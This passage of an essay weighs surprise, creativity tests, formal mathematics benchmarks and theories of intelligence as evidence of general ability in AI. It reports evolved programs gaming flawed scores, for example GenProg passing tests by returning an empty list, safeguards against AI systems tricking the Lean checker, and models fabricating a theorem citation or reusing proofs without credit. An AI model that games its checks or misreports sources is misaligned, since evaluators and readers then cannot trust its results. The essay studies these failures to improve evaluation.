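Riedl kept the emphasis on creating things but dropped the requirement that the designer be baffled. In Lovelace 2.0, a human evaluator chooses a type of artefact, such as a story or a painting, and sets constraints in ordinary language. The agent has to produce something that the evaluator accepts as an artefact of that type and that meets every constraint to the evaluator's satisfaction. A referee who knows the art form can veto a request that would be unrealistic for an average person. Riedl's example asks for a love story in which aliens kidnap a boy, while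 the girl he loves teams up with a talking cat to save the world. The story need not be better than an unskilled person could manage.

Each evaluator begins with one constraint and adds another in each round until the agent fails. Riedl scores the agent by averaging the rounds in which it failed. If three evaluators record failures at four, six and eight constraints, the score is 6. Riedl calls this the average number of challenges passed, but that average is 5, since the formula counts the failed round. The test has no pass mark, so it can only rank agents, not certify them as intelligent.

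A sceptical evaluator can choose constraints they expect to defeat the machine, and so should be surprised when it meets them. This improves on the original test because the evaluator has to write down the expectation before seeing the result. The machine must also succeed at a task, not just baffle the evaluator.

In 2014 Riedl reported that no story generator could pass the revised test. Today's chatbots easily write the talking-cat story, and their developers train them to follow lists of written instructions. Meeting the constraints is now much more like the trained test in the earlier likelihood-ratio example than the untrained task. The sceptic can add constraints only as long as the referee thinks an average person could meet them. The revised test fixes the evaluator's expectation in advance, but it doesn't account for what the developers trained the system to do.

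### Design, observation, surprise

Researchers in artificial life, who build simple lifelike systems in software and robots, had a related problem in the 1990s. They often called a behaviour "emergent" when it appeared without anyone having programmed it directly, and some used the word as a substitute for explaining what had happened. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère (1999), in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, proposed a test to decide when a system had earned the label:

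- **Design.** The designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its parts, in one language.
- **Observation.** An observer who knows the design fully describes the behaviour of the whole system, in a second language.
- **Surprise.** The two languages differ, and the causal link between the local rules and the overall behaviour is not obvious to the observer.

One of their cases is Langton's ant, a simulated insect on a grid of black and white squares. At each step, the ant moves forward one square. If the new square is white, the ant paints it black and turns right. If it is black, the ant paints it white and turns left. After thousands of moves, the ant begins to build a "highway", a repeating pattern of fixed width that extends indefinitely in one direction. The ant passes the test because the rules cover only squares and turns, and the highway still surprises people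 who know them.

A robot that follows walls does not qualify as a case of emergence, because an observer who knows its two designed behaviours, avoiding obstacles and seeking walls, can easily see that it will end up travelling alongside a wall. A simulated flock of birds is harder to classify. Each bird follows three rules, which are to avoid crowding, match its neighbours' heading and stay near them. The flock was a clear case of emergence when it first appeared in 1987, but Ronald and colleagues thought it might no longer qualify, because its wide use in computer graphics had made it familiar.

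This test deals with surprise caused by carelessness, such as Turing's, better than Turing did. The observer has to know the design and still find its link to the behaviour hard to see, so a surprise that disappears after a moment's thought doesn't count. But the ant shows why the test shouldn't be used to measure ability. The ant passes even though it can only paint squares, and the self-sorting lists of Zhang and colleagues probably would too. Emergence in this sense is a relation between a design, a behaviour and somebody's understanding, and it doesn't depend on whether the behaviour is useful.

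Ronald and Sipper later noticed that people can also expect to be surprised. They called this "unsurprising surprise" and compared it to planning your own surprise birthday party. An engineer who evolves a litter robot expects it to work in a way that is hard to explain. Developers of large language models similarly expect a larger model to acquire new skills, but often can't say which ones. A new skill may astonish users but barely change the developers' opinion of the method that produced it.

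### New, surprising and valuable

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden counts an idea or object as creative only if it is new, surprising and valuable, in her essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010). The value requirement excludes Langton's ant and Turing's number program, because endless unpredictable output isn't creative if it is worthless.

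Boden also distinguishes between ideas that are new to the person who has them and ideas that are new in human history, a distinction the other definitions don't make. A schoolchild who rediscovers a theorem has done something creative in the first sense, which Boden thinks is the one that matters for understanding how minds work.

Boden distinguishes three kinds of surprise. Something may surprise us because it was statistically unlikely, as when an outsider wins the Derby. An idea may surprise us because we hadn't noticed that our existing style of thinking allowed it. Or an idea may have seemed impossible until someone had it, because it required a change to the style itself. Boden finds the last kind the most interesting.

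A joke-writing program called JAPE shows how easily a computer can produce the mildest kind of surprise. One of its jokes is "What do you call a depressed train? A low-comotive." It fills in templates for nine types of pun using a network of more than 30,000 entries that records how words sound and what they mean. A listener who doesn't know the template may be surprised and amused, but the program can only make puns.

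The deepest kind, transformation, is hard to assign because it depends on the observer. In a comment on the essay, Alan Bundy gives the example of rugby, whose governing body often changes the rules. A team that finds a clever new tactic explores what the rules allow, while a rule change transforms the game. But the governing body is also exploring a larger space of possible rules, within limits such as safety and entertainment. A rule change is therefore a transformation to an observer who considers only the players' rules, but an exploration to one who sees the wider space. Bundy adds that when a program changes its own rules, a human programmer has usually built that wider space in advance.

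The condition of value is even harder to apply. Boden accepts that "valuable" has too many meanings to count, that values differ between groups and over time, and that even experts may at first see no value in a radical idea. She notes that in some scientific work, such as the design of drug molecules, people can state the criteria clearly enough for a program to apply them. In most other cases, two people who agree about everything a machine did may still disagree about whether it was creative. Her definition was meant for creativity. As a measure of general ability, it also lacks any requirement of breadth, so a program that composed brilliantly but couldn't add could meet all three of her conditions.

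### Surprise in bits

Mathematics offers two ways to put a number on surprise, and the difference between them matters a good deal for judging AI. The simpler one is surprisal, which depends only on how probable an event was. For an event E with probability p(E),

surprisal = −log₂ p(E)

Surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of an event's probability adds one bit. A fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit, and an event with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits.

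In the earlier likelihood-ratio example, success at the untrained task had an overall probability of 0.096, which gives it a surprisal of about 3.4 bits. Any result from rolling a ten-sided die has a surprisal of 3.3 bits, which is nearly as high. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2022), in *DeepCreativity*, point out that when ten events are equally likely, each is improbable, but nobody is surprised when one of them happens. Turing's number program is a more extreme case, because each reply has a surprisal of about 53 bits to someone who thinks all sixteen-figure replies equally likely.

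The second measure is Bayesian surprise, which depends on how far the event changes what the observer believes. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, define it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the observer's beliefs after the event (the posterior) from the beliefs before it (the prior). For a list of rival hypotheses H,

Bayesian surprise = Σ p(H | E) × log₂ [ p(H | E) / p(H) ]

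For each hypothesis, we divide its new probability by its old one, take the logarithm, and multiply the result by the new probability. Then we add up the results. If no probability has changed, every ratio is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and so is the total.

Success at the untrained task raises the probability of general ability from 0.20 to 0.833 and lowers that of narrowness from 0.80 to 0.167. The calculation is

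0.833 × log₂(0.833/0.20) + 0.167 × log₂(0.167/0.80) ≈ 1.72 − 0.38 ≈ 1.3 bits

Now suppose the system's answer is exactly 100 words long, which has a probability of 0.01 whether the system is general or narrow. The surprisal is 6.6 bits, almost twice that of the success. But because this length is equally likely under both hypotheses, the probability of general ability stays at 0.20 and the Bayesian surprise is zero.

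| Event | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | General ability afterwards | Bayesian surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the trained test | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.004 |
| Fails the trained test | 0.17 | 2.6 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Succeeds at the untrained task | 0.096 | 3.4 | 0.83 | 1.3 |
| Fails the untrained task | 0.904 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Answer is exactly 100 words long | 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.20 | 0 |

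An improbable result is therefore evidence of ability only if it is more probable for an able system than for its rival. Itti and Baldi warn that systems that look for outliers will pick out an observation that is very unlikely under both hypotheses, even though it gives almost no evidence about which is true. Each frame of television static, for example, is a new and extremely improbable pattern, but once viewers have realised that the screen shows static, further frames don't change their beliefs.

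Delacroix's two senses of surprise correspond roughly to these two measures, though Delacroix notes that some philosophers would doubt whether it is wise to quantify the stronger sense. It is hard, for example, to measure in bits the difference between hearing your own singing voice for the first time and discovering a foreign culture.

Bayesian surprise is the best of the definitions for judging evidence, but it measures how informative a result is, not which hypothesis the result favours. In the table, failing the trained test produces about thirty times as much Bayesian surprise as passing it, and the failure counts against general ability. Itti and Baldi also developed the measure to study attention, not to assess ability. They recorded the eye movements of eight people watching video clips and found that 72% of the shifts in gaze went to places that their model rated as more surprising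 than average. The figure was 84% when four viewers looked at the same spot. That is good evidence about what attracts attention, but a feat by an AI system can attract a lot of attention without being good evidence of its ability.

The measure also depends on the observer's list of hypotheses. In the example, the observer considers only a general system and a narrow one. If the real explanation is neither, the observer will still credit one of them.

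### Surprise from a flaw in the task

People often overlook the possibility that a surprising result came from a faulty task. Digital evolution has many examples. Researchers in this field let a population of programs or simulated creatures reproduce with random changes, and give the highest scorers the most offspring. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of results that surprised the people running the experiments.

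In the early 1990s Karl Sims tried to evolve creatures that could move across simulated ground. He scored each by its average speed over ten seconds, hoping for legs or snake-like movements. Instead, the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and gained brief speed by falling over. Some somersaulted to travel further. To prevent this, Sims had to let each creature settle before scoring began.

Other researchers used a system called GenProg to repair a faulty sorting program. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed every test because it contains no numbers out of order.

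In 1997 Robert Feldt wanted to evolve software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. These solutions applied a force too large for the simulator to store, so the number rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded a perfectly gentle landing, although the landing would have been catastrophic for a real aircraft.

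In all three cases the researchers were surprised and the process was repeatable, so the results were not a hardware fluke. Someone who saw only Feldt's scores would have become much more confident that evolution had mastered braking. The surprise was a good reason to investigate but not yet a reason to credit the software with skill, and when Feldt investigated, he found an error in his simulator.

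A possible loophole weakens the evidence just as possible hidden training did in the worked example. If there is a one-in-twenty chance of a loophole that would let either type of system pass nine times in ten, a success raises the probability of general ability to 0.62 rather than 0.83.

Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions because they were striking, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often a surprising success comes from a flaw. The collection also has a category for cases where evolution found better solutions than the experimenters had thought possible. But Lehman and colleagues judge that digital evolution probably surprises people most often through a mismatch between what researchers meant to reward and what they actually rewarded.

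### Surprising to whom, and when

Lehman and colleagues describe surprise as part of the experimenter's subjective experience, and every other definition here also refers to a person. Turing knew the circuit but had calculated hastily. Bringsjord's designer can inspect the whole machine and has a year or two to think. Riedl's evaluator has just written the constraints, and the observer in the emergence test knows all the local rules. Even François Chollet's theory of intelligence specifies whose knowledge matters, because it calls for tasks that are new to the developer.

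Franceschelli and Musolesi measure surprise with a neural network instead of human judges. They trained the network on nineteenth-century American poems, then measured how much learning from a new poem would change it. Later twentieth-century poems generally scored as more surprising than earlier ones, except those from the last movement they tested. A network trained on modern poetry would have given the same poems different scores.

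The two measures in bits also depend on what the observer already believes. The observer in the worked example began with a probability of 0.20 that the system was general and got 1.3 bits of Bayesian surprise from the untrained success. A colleague who began at 0.80 would get only 0.25 bits from the same success. If the system then succeeds at a second, independent task with the same odds, the first observer gets just 0.2 bits, because the first success has already made them fairly confident. The likelihood ratio is 20 in all three cases, so the evidence is equally strong, but the surprise is more than four-fifths lower in the second and third.

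A claim that an AI system did something surprising is therefore incomplete unless we know who was surprised, what they knew about the system and its training, and when they formed their expectation. In the tractor case, we learn little from the user's surprise if the user had never heard of language models, and more if the user had seen the training data and predicted failure. Ronald and colleagues suggest that researchers could write down what they expect before they run the system. A dated prediction would at least stop people from deciding afterwards how surprised they had been.

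## The case for mathematics and other formal tasks

Surprise is an awkward measure because it depends on the observer. Defenders of formal tasks start with an advantage, since the validity of a proof doesn't depend on who reads it or what they expected. We need to know that a system succeeded before we ask what its success implies about general ability, and with an improvised task that is often a matter of opinion. The Microsoft researchers who tested GPT-4, for example, had to decide for themselves whether its drawing was a recognisable unicorn. A checkmate or a long multiplication can be checked against fixed rules, without that kind of judgement.

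### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians usually check a proof by reading it, which is slow and sometimes misses errors. They can also write it in Lean, a computer language for stating theorems and proofs exactly. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, and Lean rejects the proof if any step fails.

An even number is twice some whole number, so any two even numbers can be written as 2a and 2b, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2(a + b), which is also even because a + b is a whole number. Once the proof assistant's kernel has confirmed the algebra and the match with the definition, the result is established for every pair of even numbers, whereas a program that tested a million pairs would establish it only for those pairs.

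A proof assistant's kernel can confirm a proof that it could never have found and that few people could follow. Examiners can therefore use it to assess proofs from an AI system that is better at mathematics than they are.

An AI system might try to trick the checker. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes how a benchmark for the research organisation Epoch AI guards against this with Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the statement the examiners wrote, without redefining terms or assuming anything beyond Lean's standard axioms. It then runs the whole proof through the kernel again, on a machine the AI system can't reach.

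Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement means what the mathematician intended. The GenProg repair program passed its tests by returning an empty list, and the same trick would work in Lean if somebody defined a correct sorting program as one whose output is in order. Lean would then accept a valid proof that a useless program was correct. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 AI-generated results on open problems, 42% of them with a complete Lean proof. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) pointed out in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. People still have to check the statements, but this is much less work than checking the proofs, which are usually far longer. Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, did this for the benchmark by reviewing each statement that software had translated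 into Lean.

### Harder questions, and new ones

Defenders also value the range of difficulty in mathematics, which runs from school sums to unsolved problems, with the same standard of correctness throughout. When a test becomes too easy, researchers can write a harder one. They can also give each new system the same questions as the last and compare the results.

Early mathematics benchmarks often needed harder questions. Skuse's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* begins with a 2019 Google DeepMind collection of more than 100 million computer-generated questions at school level, such as finding the probability of drawing three particular letters from a jumble. The best models scored about 35% at first and over 90% by 2023.

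Two tests from 2021 used problems that people had written. GSM8K had 8,500 word problems that took two to eight steps to solve, and GPT-4 scored 92% on it. MATH had 12,500 problems from school competitions. An average doctoral student in computer science scored about 40% on it, and the best models of the time scored 5%. By 2024 OpenAI's o1 had reached 94.8%.

Epoch AI then created FrontierMath, a much harder benchmark. The first version had 350 new problems, from advanced undergraduate to research level, with the 50 hardest called Tier 4. Each has a short answer, such as a whole number, that a computer can check. To keep the answers out of training data, Epoch AI published only twelve problems. But OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, received the questions and solutions for 247 of the 300 easier problems and 30 of the 50 hardest.

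In 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set a record with 29% on the easier tiers and 10% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on a corrected version of Tier 4, which means the model missed about one of the 43 problems.

A short answer is easy to mark, but a system can get it right for the wrong reasons. Epoch AI tried Deep Think on an Olympiad problem about a snail crossing a board full of hidden monsters. The snail goes back to the start whenever it meets one, and the problem is to find how many attempts it needs to be sure of getting across. The answer is three, which is surprisingly few for a board with 2,023 columns. Deep Think answered "three" in four of its ten tries, and its reasoning was completely wrong each time. A test that marked only the answer would have given it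 40% on this problem.

The answers to FrontierMath's problems are meant to be hard to guess, but Epoch AI doubted how well the problems measured creativity. The people who wrote the problems had rated them for the background knowledge, precision and creativity they required. Deep Think did worse on problems rated higher for knowledge (a correlation of −0.22) and precision (−0.24), but the correlation with creativity was weak (−0.09). Epoch AI's explanation is that knowledge can replace creativity, because a system that knows the right technique doesn't have to invent it.

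### What a gold medal could show

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six problems for school pupils, avoids the problem of lucky answers because its judges mark full proofs. In 2024 two specialised Google systems solved four of the problems after people had translated them into formal language. In 2025 experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five from the ordinary text, within the contest's time limits. This was enough for a gold medal, and it made headlines.

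Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal revealed little about progress. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rates an easy problem at 5 and an extremely hard one at 50. The five problems the models solved were rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25. Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 that May, and one of Google's specialised systems had solved one rated 40 the year before. The sixth problem was rated 50, higher than any problem an AI system had solved.

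The table compares the scores of hypothetical systems on the 2025 paper and on an invented paper with the more usual mix of two easy, two medium and two hard problems, rated 5, 10, 20, 25, 35 and 45. Each system solves every problem up to some rating and none above it.

| Hardest rating the system can solve | Score on the 2025 paper | Score on the invented paper |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 4 |
| 40 | 5 | 5 |
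| 45 | 5 | 6 |

All three systems win gold on the 2025 paper. A score of five has a likelihood ratio of 1 between any two of them, so it can't help us tell them apart. Real systems miss some easy problems and solve some hard ones, but we still learn most from questions that we aren't sure the system can answer.

The medal was some evidence of reliability, since each model had a single submission and Epoch AI found no logical gap in any of the five proofs. It also found that the models' solutions were laborious on the problem that was easiest for people. A person can see from a sketch that removing one line leaves a smaller version of the same puzzle, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra to prove it.

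### First Proof

First Proof, a project run by university mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems. Anyone could take part in a trial in February 2026, so the organisers couldn't tell how much help people had given the systems. For the second round, they ran every system themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes that round in full.

Mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had solved in their own work, with proofs of at most eight pages that had never appeared in public. Before the test, each contributor recorded how new the argument was and how hard the problem had been. The organisers also tried the candidate problems on several leading models, with a limit of thirty minutes, and none solved any of the ten they kept. The problems were therefore just beyond what ordinary use of a model could solve, which is where the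 Olympiad analysis suggests they should be. But the scores don't measure what share of all research problems a system could solve. That share would probably be higher, because the trial runs removed some of the easier candidates.

Four systems took part, each with 24 hours and no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses from university teams, meaning software that calls a model many times and has its work checked, often by other models. All four had to use publicly available models. Castelvecchi (2026) notes in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that this ruled out Google's specialised system Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

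Thirty specialists marked the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. At least two of them read each solution. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning an expert could fix any error so easily that nobody would need to check the fix.

Seven of the ten problems had a passing answer from at least one system. ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, passed on six, and it produced nothing for another because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) passed on five each, and Princeton's harness passed on one. ProofCouncil cost $3,186 to run and the UCLA harness $4,799, compared with $117 for ChatGPT alone.

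In one of the best results, ProofCouncil solved a problem about random processes by a new route and proved an intermediate result stronger than the one in the human solution, which had taken its three authors four or five weeks. But the time people needed to solve a problem poorly predicted whether the AI systems could solve it. Two systems gave essentially flawless proofs of a result that had taken its authors four or five months, but none made substantial progress on a problem that Larry Guth of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had solved in about two weeks, spending a third of his time on it.

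Guth's problem also produced the worst failure. ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to one of Guth's papers, which contains no such theorem. Princeton's harness made up a definition in another problem. More generally, the referees complained that the solutions were very detailed on routine steps but too brief on the hard ones, sometimes with only "standard arguments" as the justification for a key claim.

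Another problem was a variant of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands, which Richard Schwartz of Brown University had recently proved after about four years of intermittent work. Three systems solved the variant by adapting his published proof. Some copied his terminology and even the letters he used as labels, and none gave him proper credit. Schwartz had predicted that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, so the systems' success is much less informative than it would have been without the proof.

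*Nature* ran Castelvecchi's report under the headline that humans had outperformed AI. In one sense the design guaranteed that result, because every problem came from people who had already solved it. Nobody asked a single mathematician to solve all ten problems in a day, across fields from computability to geometry.

In October 2026 the organisers ran a third round with ten new problems, whose known proofs could be up to twelve pages long. First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil solved nine and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. Every problem was solved by at least one system. The scores were higher than in June, but the problems were different, so the rise isn't an exact measure of progress. Costs had fallen to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for Astra alone. Citation improved but remained weak, and only four of Astra's ten solutions gave adequate credit to earlier work. A system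 based on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, made major errors in every solution.

### Problems nobody has solved

An open problem has no published solution for a model to memorise. It also lets researchers test directly whether AI can extend mathematics, which is what they most want to know. But answers are hard to mark when nobody knows the correct one.

FrontierMath: Open Problems uses problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians had searched for one without success. To check a proposed grid, a computer only has to compare 222,778 pairs of rows. In August 2026, Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by AI after a team of three people and Claude reported a solution.

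A checking program confirms that an answer is right, but not who found it. Also in August, a team solved another of the problems with AI help, and one member said it would probably be impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. According to the change log in *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI first marked that problem as solved by humans, then in September added a label for joint work in which the AI was instrumental. Epoch AI also runs each system without human help, which avoids this difficulty.

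*FrontierMath Erdős* uses Lean, which allows it to include problems whose solution is a general proof. Bloom, who runs a website that collects questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 statements that he considered among the most difficult and interesting still open. He had criticised using the whole collection as a benchmark, because many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods. A system has to prove or disprove each statement, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. At the launch in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

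Fixed sets like these also deal with selective reporting, because when every system attempts every problem, we know how often each system failed. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao on famous AI results: "Successes are announced and failures are not." The tractor story has the same weakness. We can roughly estimate a success rate for OpenAI's October release, since Leech and colleagues report that the company had posed about 4,000 problems. The 372 results, some of which settle only special cases, are about 9% of that total.

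### Easy to check, easy to train for

The strongest objection is that automatic marking, which makes formal tasks good for testing, also makes them good for training. A developer can let a system attempt millions of problems and reinforce whatever led to correct answers. The marked solutions can also become training material for the next system. Epoch AI reports that Google used AlphaProof, one of its specialised Olympiad systems, to generate training data for Deep Think. Mathematics is therefore close to the heavily trained test in the earlier example, where a pass had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2.

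Defenders can reasonably reply that training for mathematics doesn't count against a system if the question is whether it can do mathematics. A student who has practised and can now solve new problems has learned the subject. A proof of an open problem is just as valid if the system trained for it.

Their reply is weaker on general ability. They can point out that specialised systems earned the silver-medal score in 2024, whereas language models reached gold a year later, and that GPT-6 Astra is also a product for office work and programming, so it can do more than prove theorems. But this evidence of breadth comes from Astra's other work. How much its proofs add to that evidence depends on whether mathematical skill carries over to other tasks, which is a separate dispute.

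### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close variants of them, in the training data. It often happens by accident. Someone posts the questions online, other people discuss the solutions, and a developer collects those pages with the rest of its web data. Testing a model can also cause contamination if the company keeps the questions that researchers send to it. First Proof therefore did its trial runs through a service that agreed not to retain any data.

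Suppose a model can solve 40% of a benchmark's questions by reasoning, but has memorised the answers to a random 30% of them. It will get all the memorised questions right and 40% of the rest, for a score of 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40, or 58%. It would score only 40% on new questions, but no one could tell this from the 58% alone.

Contamination weakens the evidence from failures less than the evidence from successes, since having seen a solution should normally help. Epoch AI used this reasoning when it gave Deep Think two problems from the 2024 Olympiad that were published before the model's training ended. A correct proof would have shown only that the model could reproduce known work. The model failed all ten attempts at each problem, so the test did reveal a limit.

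Defenders of formal tasks point to unpublished and open problems, which prevent a system from copying an exact solution. The system may still have seen solutions to closely related problems, as Schwartz's problem showed. Adamczewski and Bloom treat contamination as a matter of degree, from reproducing a known proof to combining known methods in a way that counts as legitimate research. They admit that an expert may need a lot of time to judge where a solution falls in that range. A defender can fairly add that human mathematicians also build most of their proofs from known methods.

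### Saturation

A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Each problem in the corrected Tier 4 is worth about 2.3 percentage points, so systems scoring 98% and 95% differ by a single problem. At that level, luck and mistakes in the answer key can matter as much as ability. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June revision that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 of them and removed twelve.

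Developers train models to do well on popular benchmarks, which speeds up saturation. Skuse notes that a new mathematical benchmark is less and less likely to last more than a year. Defenders reply that harder problems are always available, and so far they have been right. Models had solved very few of the problems in the Erdős benchmark by the time they had solved most of Tier 4.

But a test can also be too hard to be informative. Four of the five systems scored zero on the Erdős problems, so the test couldn't rank those four. An open problem may also have no solution. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems are unsolvable in the form the test requires. The Erdős benchmark reduces this risk by accepting a disproof as well as a proof. Harder tests also cost more. First Proof needs new problems and about thirty referees for each round, and Howlett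 (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reports that some systems spent almost $1,000 on a single wrong answer.

### What nobody can mark

People choose formal tasks partly because they can mark the answers, so a record of success on such tasks leaves out whatever is hard to mark. Even in mathematics, most open problems don't ask for an object that a program can check, so they can't go into FrontierMath: Open Problems. Lean can check solutions to far more problems, but only if somebody can state the problem with the definitions in its library, and a system may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. Abouzaid and colleagues say that finding good conjectures and definitions is at least as important as proving things, and that they have no concrete proposal for testing it.

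Defenders of formal tasks can reply that no test measures everything, and that a reliable measure of one ability is more useful than an unreliable measure of all of them. I think they are right, as long as nobody presents the score as a measure of general ability.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) goes further and recommends that some new tests give up easy marking. They could use fields where people already judge each other's work, and check whether an AI system can publish a law review article or win a short-story contest. First Proof similarly uses referees, who worked blind in pairs or threes and still disagreed about whether one flawed proof deserved rejection or major revisions. Such tests can cover much more of what people do, but they depend on the human opinions that formal tasks were supposed to avoid.

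## Tests built from a theory of general ability

A referee can confirm that a proof is correct without a view of what general ability is, but anyone who treats the proof as evidence of general ability needs one. So does anyone who combines marks from several kinds of test. Some researchers therefore want to define general ability first and derive the tests from the definition, which should determine which tasks count and how much.

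### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about 70 definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) expresses that definition as a formula.

In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing, and the agent responds with an action. Almost any game, puzzle or exam fits this pattern. In one such game, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

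The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit. The weight is 1/1,024 when the shortest program is 10 bits long and about one in a million when it is 20 bits long.

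There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests already reward this preference. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

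The measure gives specialized systems low scores. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a high reward in one fairly complex environment and very little anywhere else. A crude learner that only records which action led to reward after each observation would score higher, because it can exploit simple regularities in a huge number of environments. A machine that could only prove theorems would score badly for the same reason, even if the theorems were famous.

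Nobody can compute the score exactly. We can find a short program for an environment, but to be sure that it is the shortest, and so be sure of K(μ), we would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those run for a very long time and others run forever, and no general method can tell them apart. Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on a random sample of environments instead, and Legg and Veness (2011) worked on building a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

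Legg and Hutter thought the definition was useful despite this. They compared it to the definition of a random sequence, since mathematicians also can't fully check whether a sequence meets that definition. If we defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed all of them. Legg and Hutter preferred a strong definition with imperfect tests, and benchmark contamination gives their argument some support.

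### Where the weights come from

The weights depend on the language the programs are written in, or in the theory's terms on the reference machine that runs them, because the length of a program varies with the language. Changing the machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two machines. This hardly matters in many uses of Kolmogorov complexity, but here each bit changes a weight by a factor of two, so a 30-bit translator could change the relative weights of two environments by a factor of about a billion.

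Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that any policy a computer could follow, even always pressing the left button, can earn almost the highest possible score under a suitably chosen reference machine. The chosen machine puts enormous weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. By similar means, AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score under the original machine, can end up with a score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure, which Hutter had helped devise, is "entirely subjective".

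A defender can say that nobody would choose such a contrived machine. In 2007 Legg and Hutter suggested allowing only simple reference machines, and they expected the choice among these to make little difference to highly capable agents. But they had no way to identify one machine as the natural choice, and in 2015 Leike and Hutter still saw no answer.

Other critics object to the preference for simplicity. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the rest. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without that appeal, the formula's weights need another justification.

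### Chollet's measure: learning instead of skill

Universal intelligence also doesn't take into account how an agent acquired its abilities. If its designers had built in the best response to every situation, the agent would get a top score without having learned anything. The measure proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) would give that agent a very low score.

Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues that developers can give a machine a skill by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, and can probably learn other things too. We can't make the same inference about a machine. Chollet thinks the only skill that demonstrates intelligence is the ability to acquire new skills across a broad range of tasks.

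The measure is therefore the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Chollet averages this over the tasks in a chosen scope, and over the different courses of practice that the system might have. The three quantities in the fraction all refer to the shortest program that performs the task well enough:

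- **Prior knowledge** is the share of that program's information that the system already has before it practises.
- **Experience** is the relevant and new information it receives during practice, as a fraction of the program's length.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share that is still missing if we combine the starting system with the shortest program that handles the practice examples perfectly.

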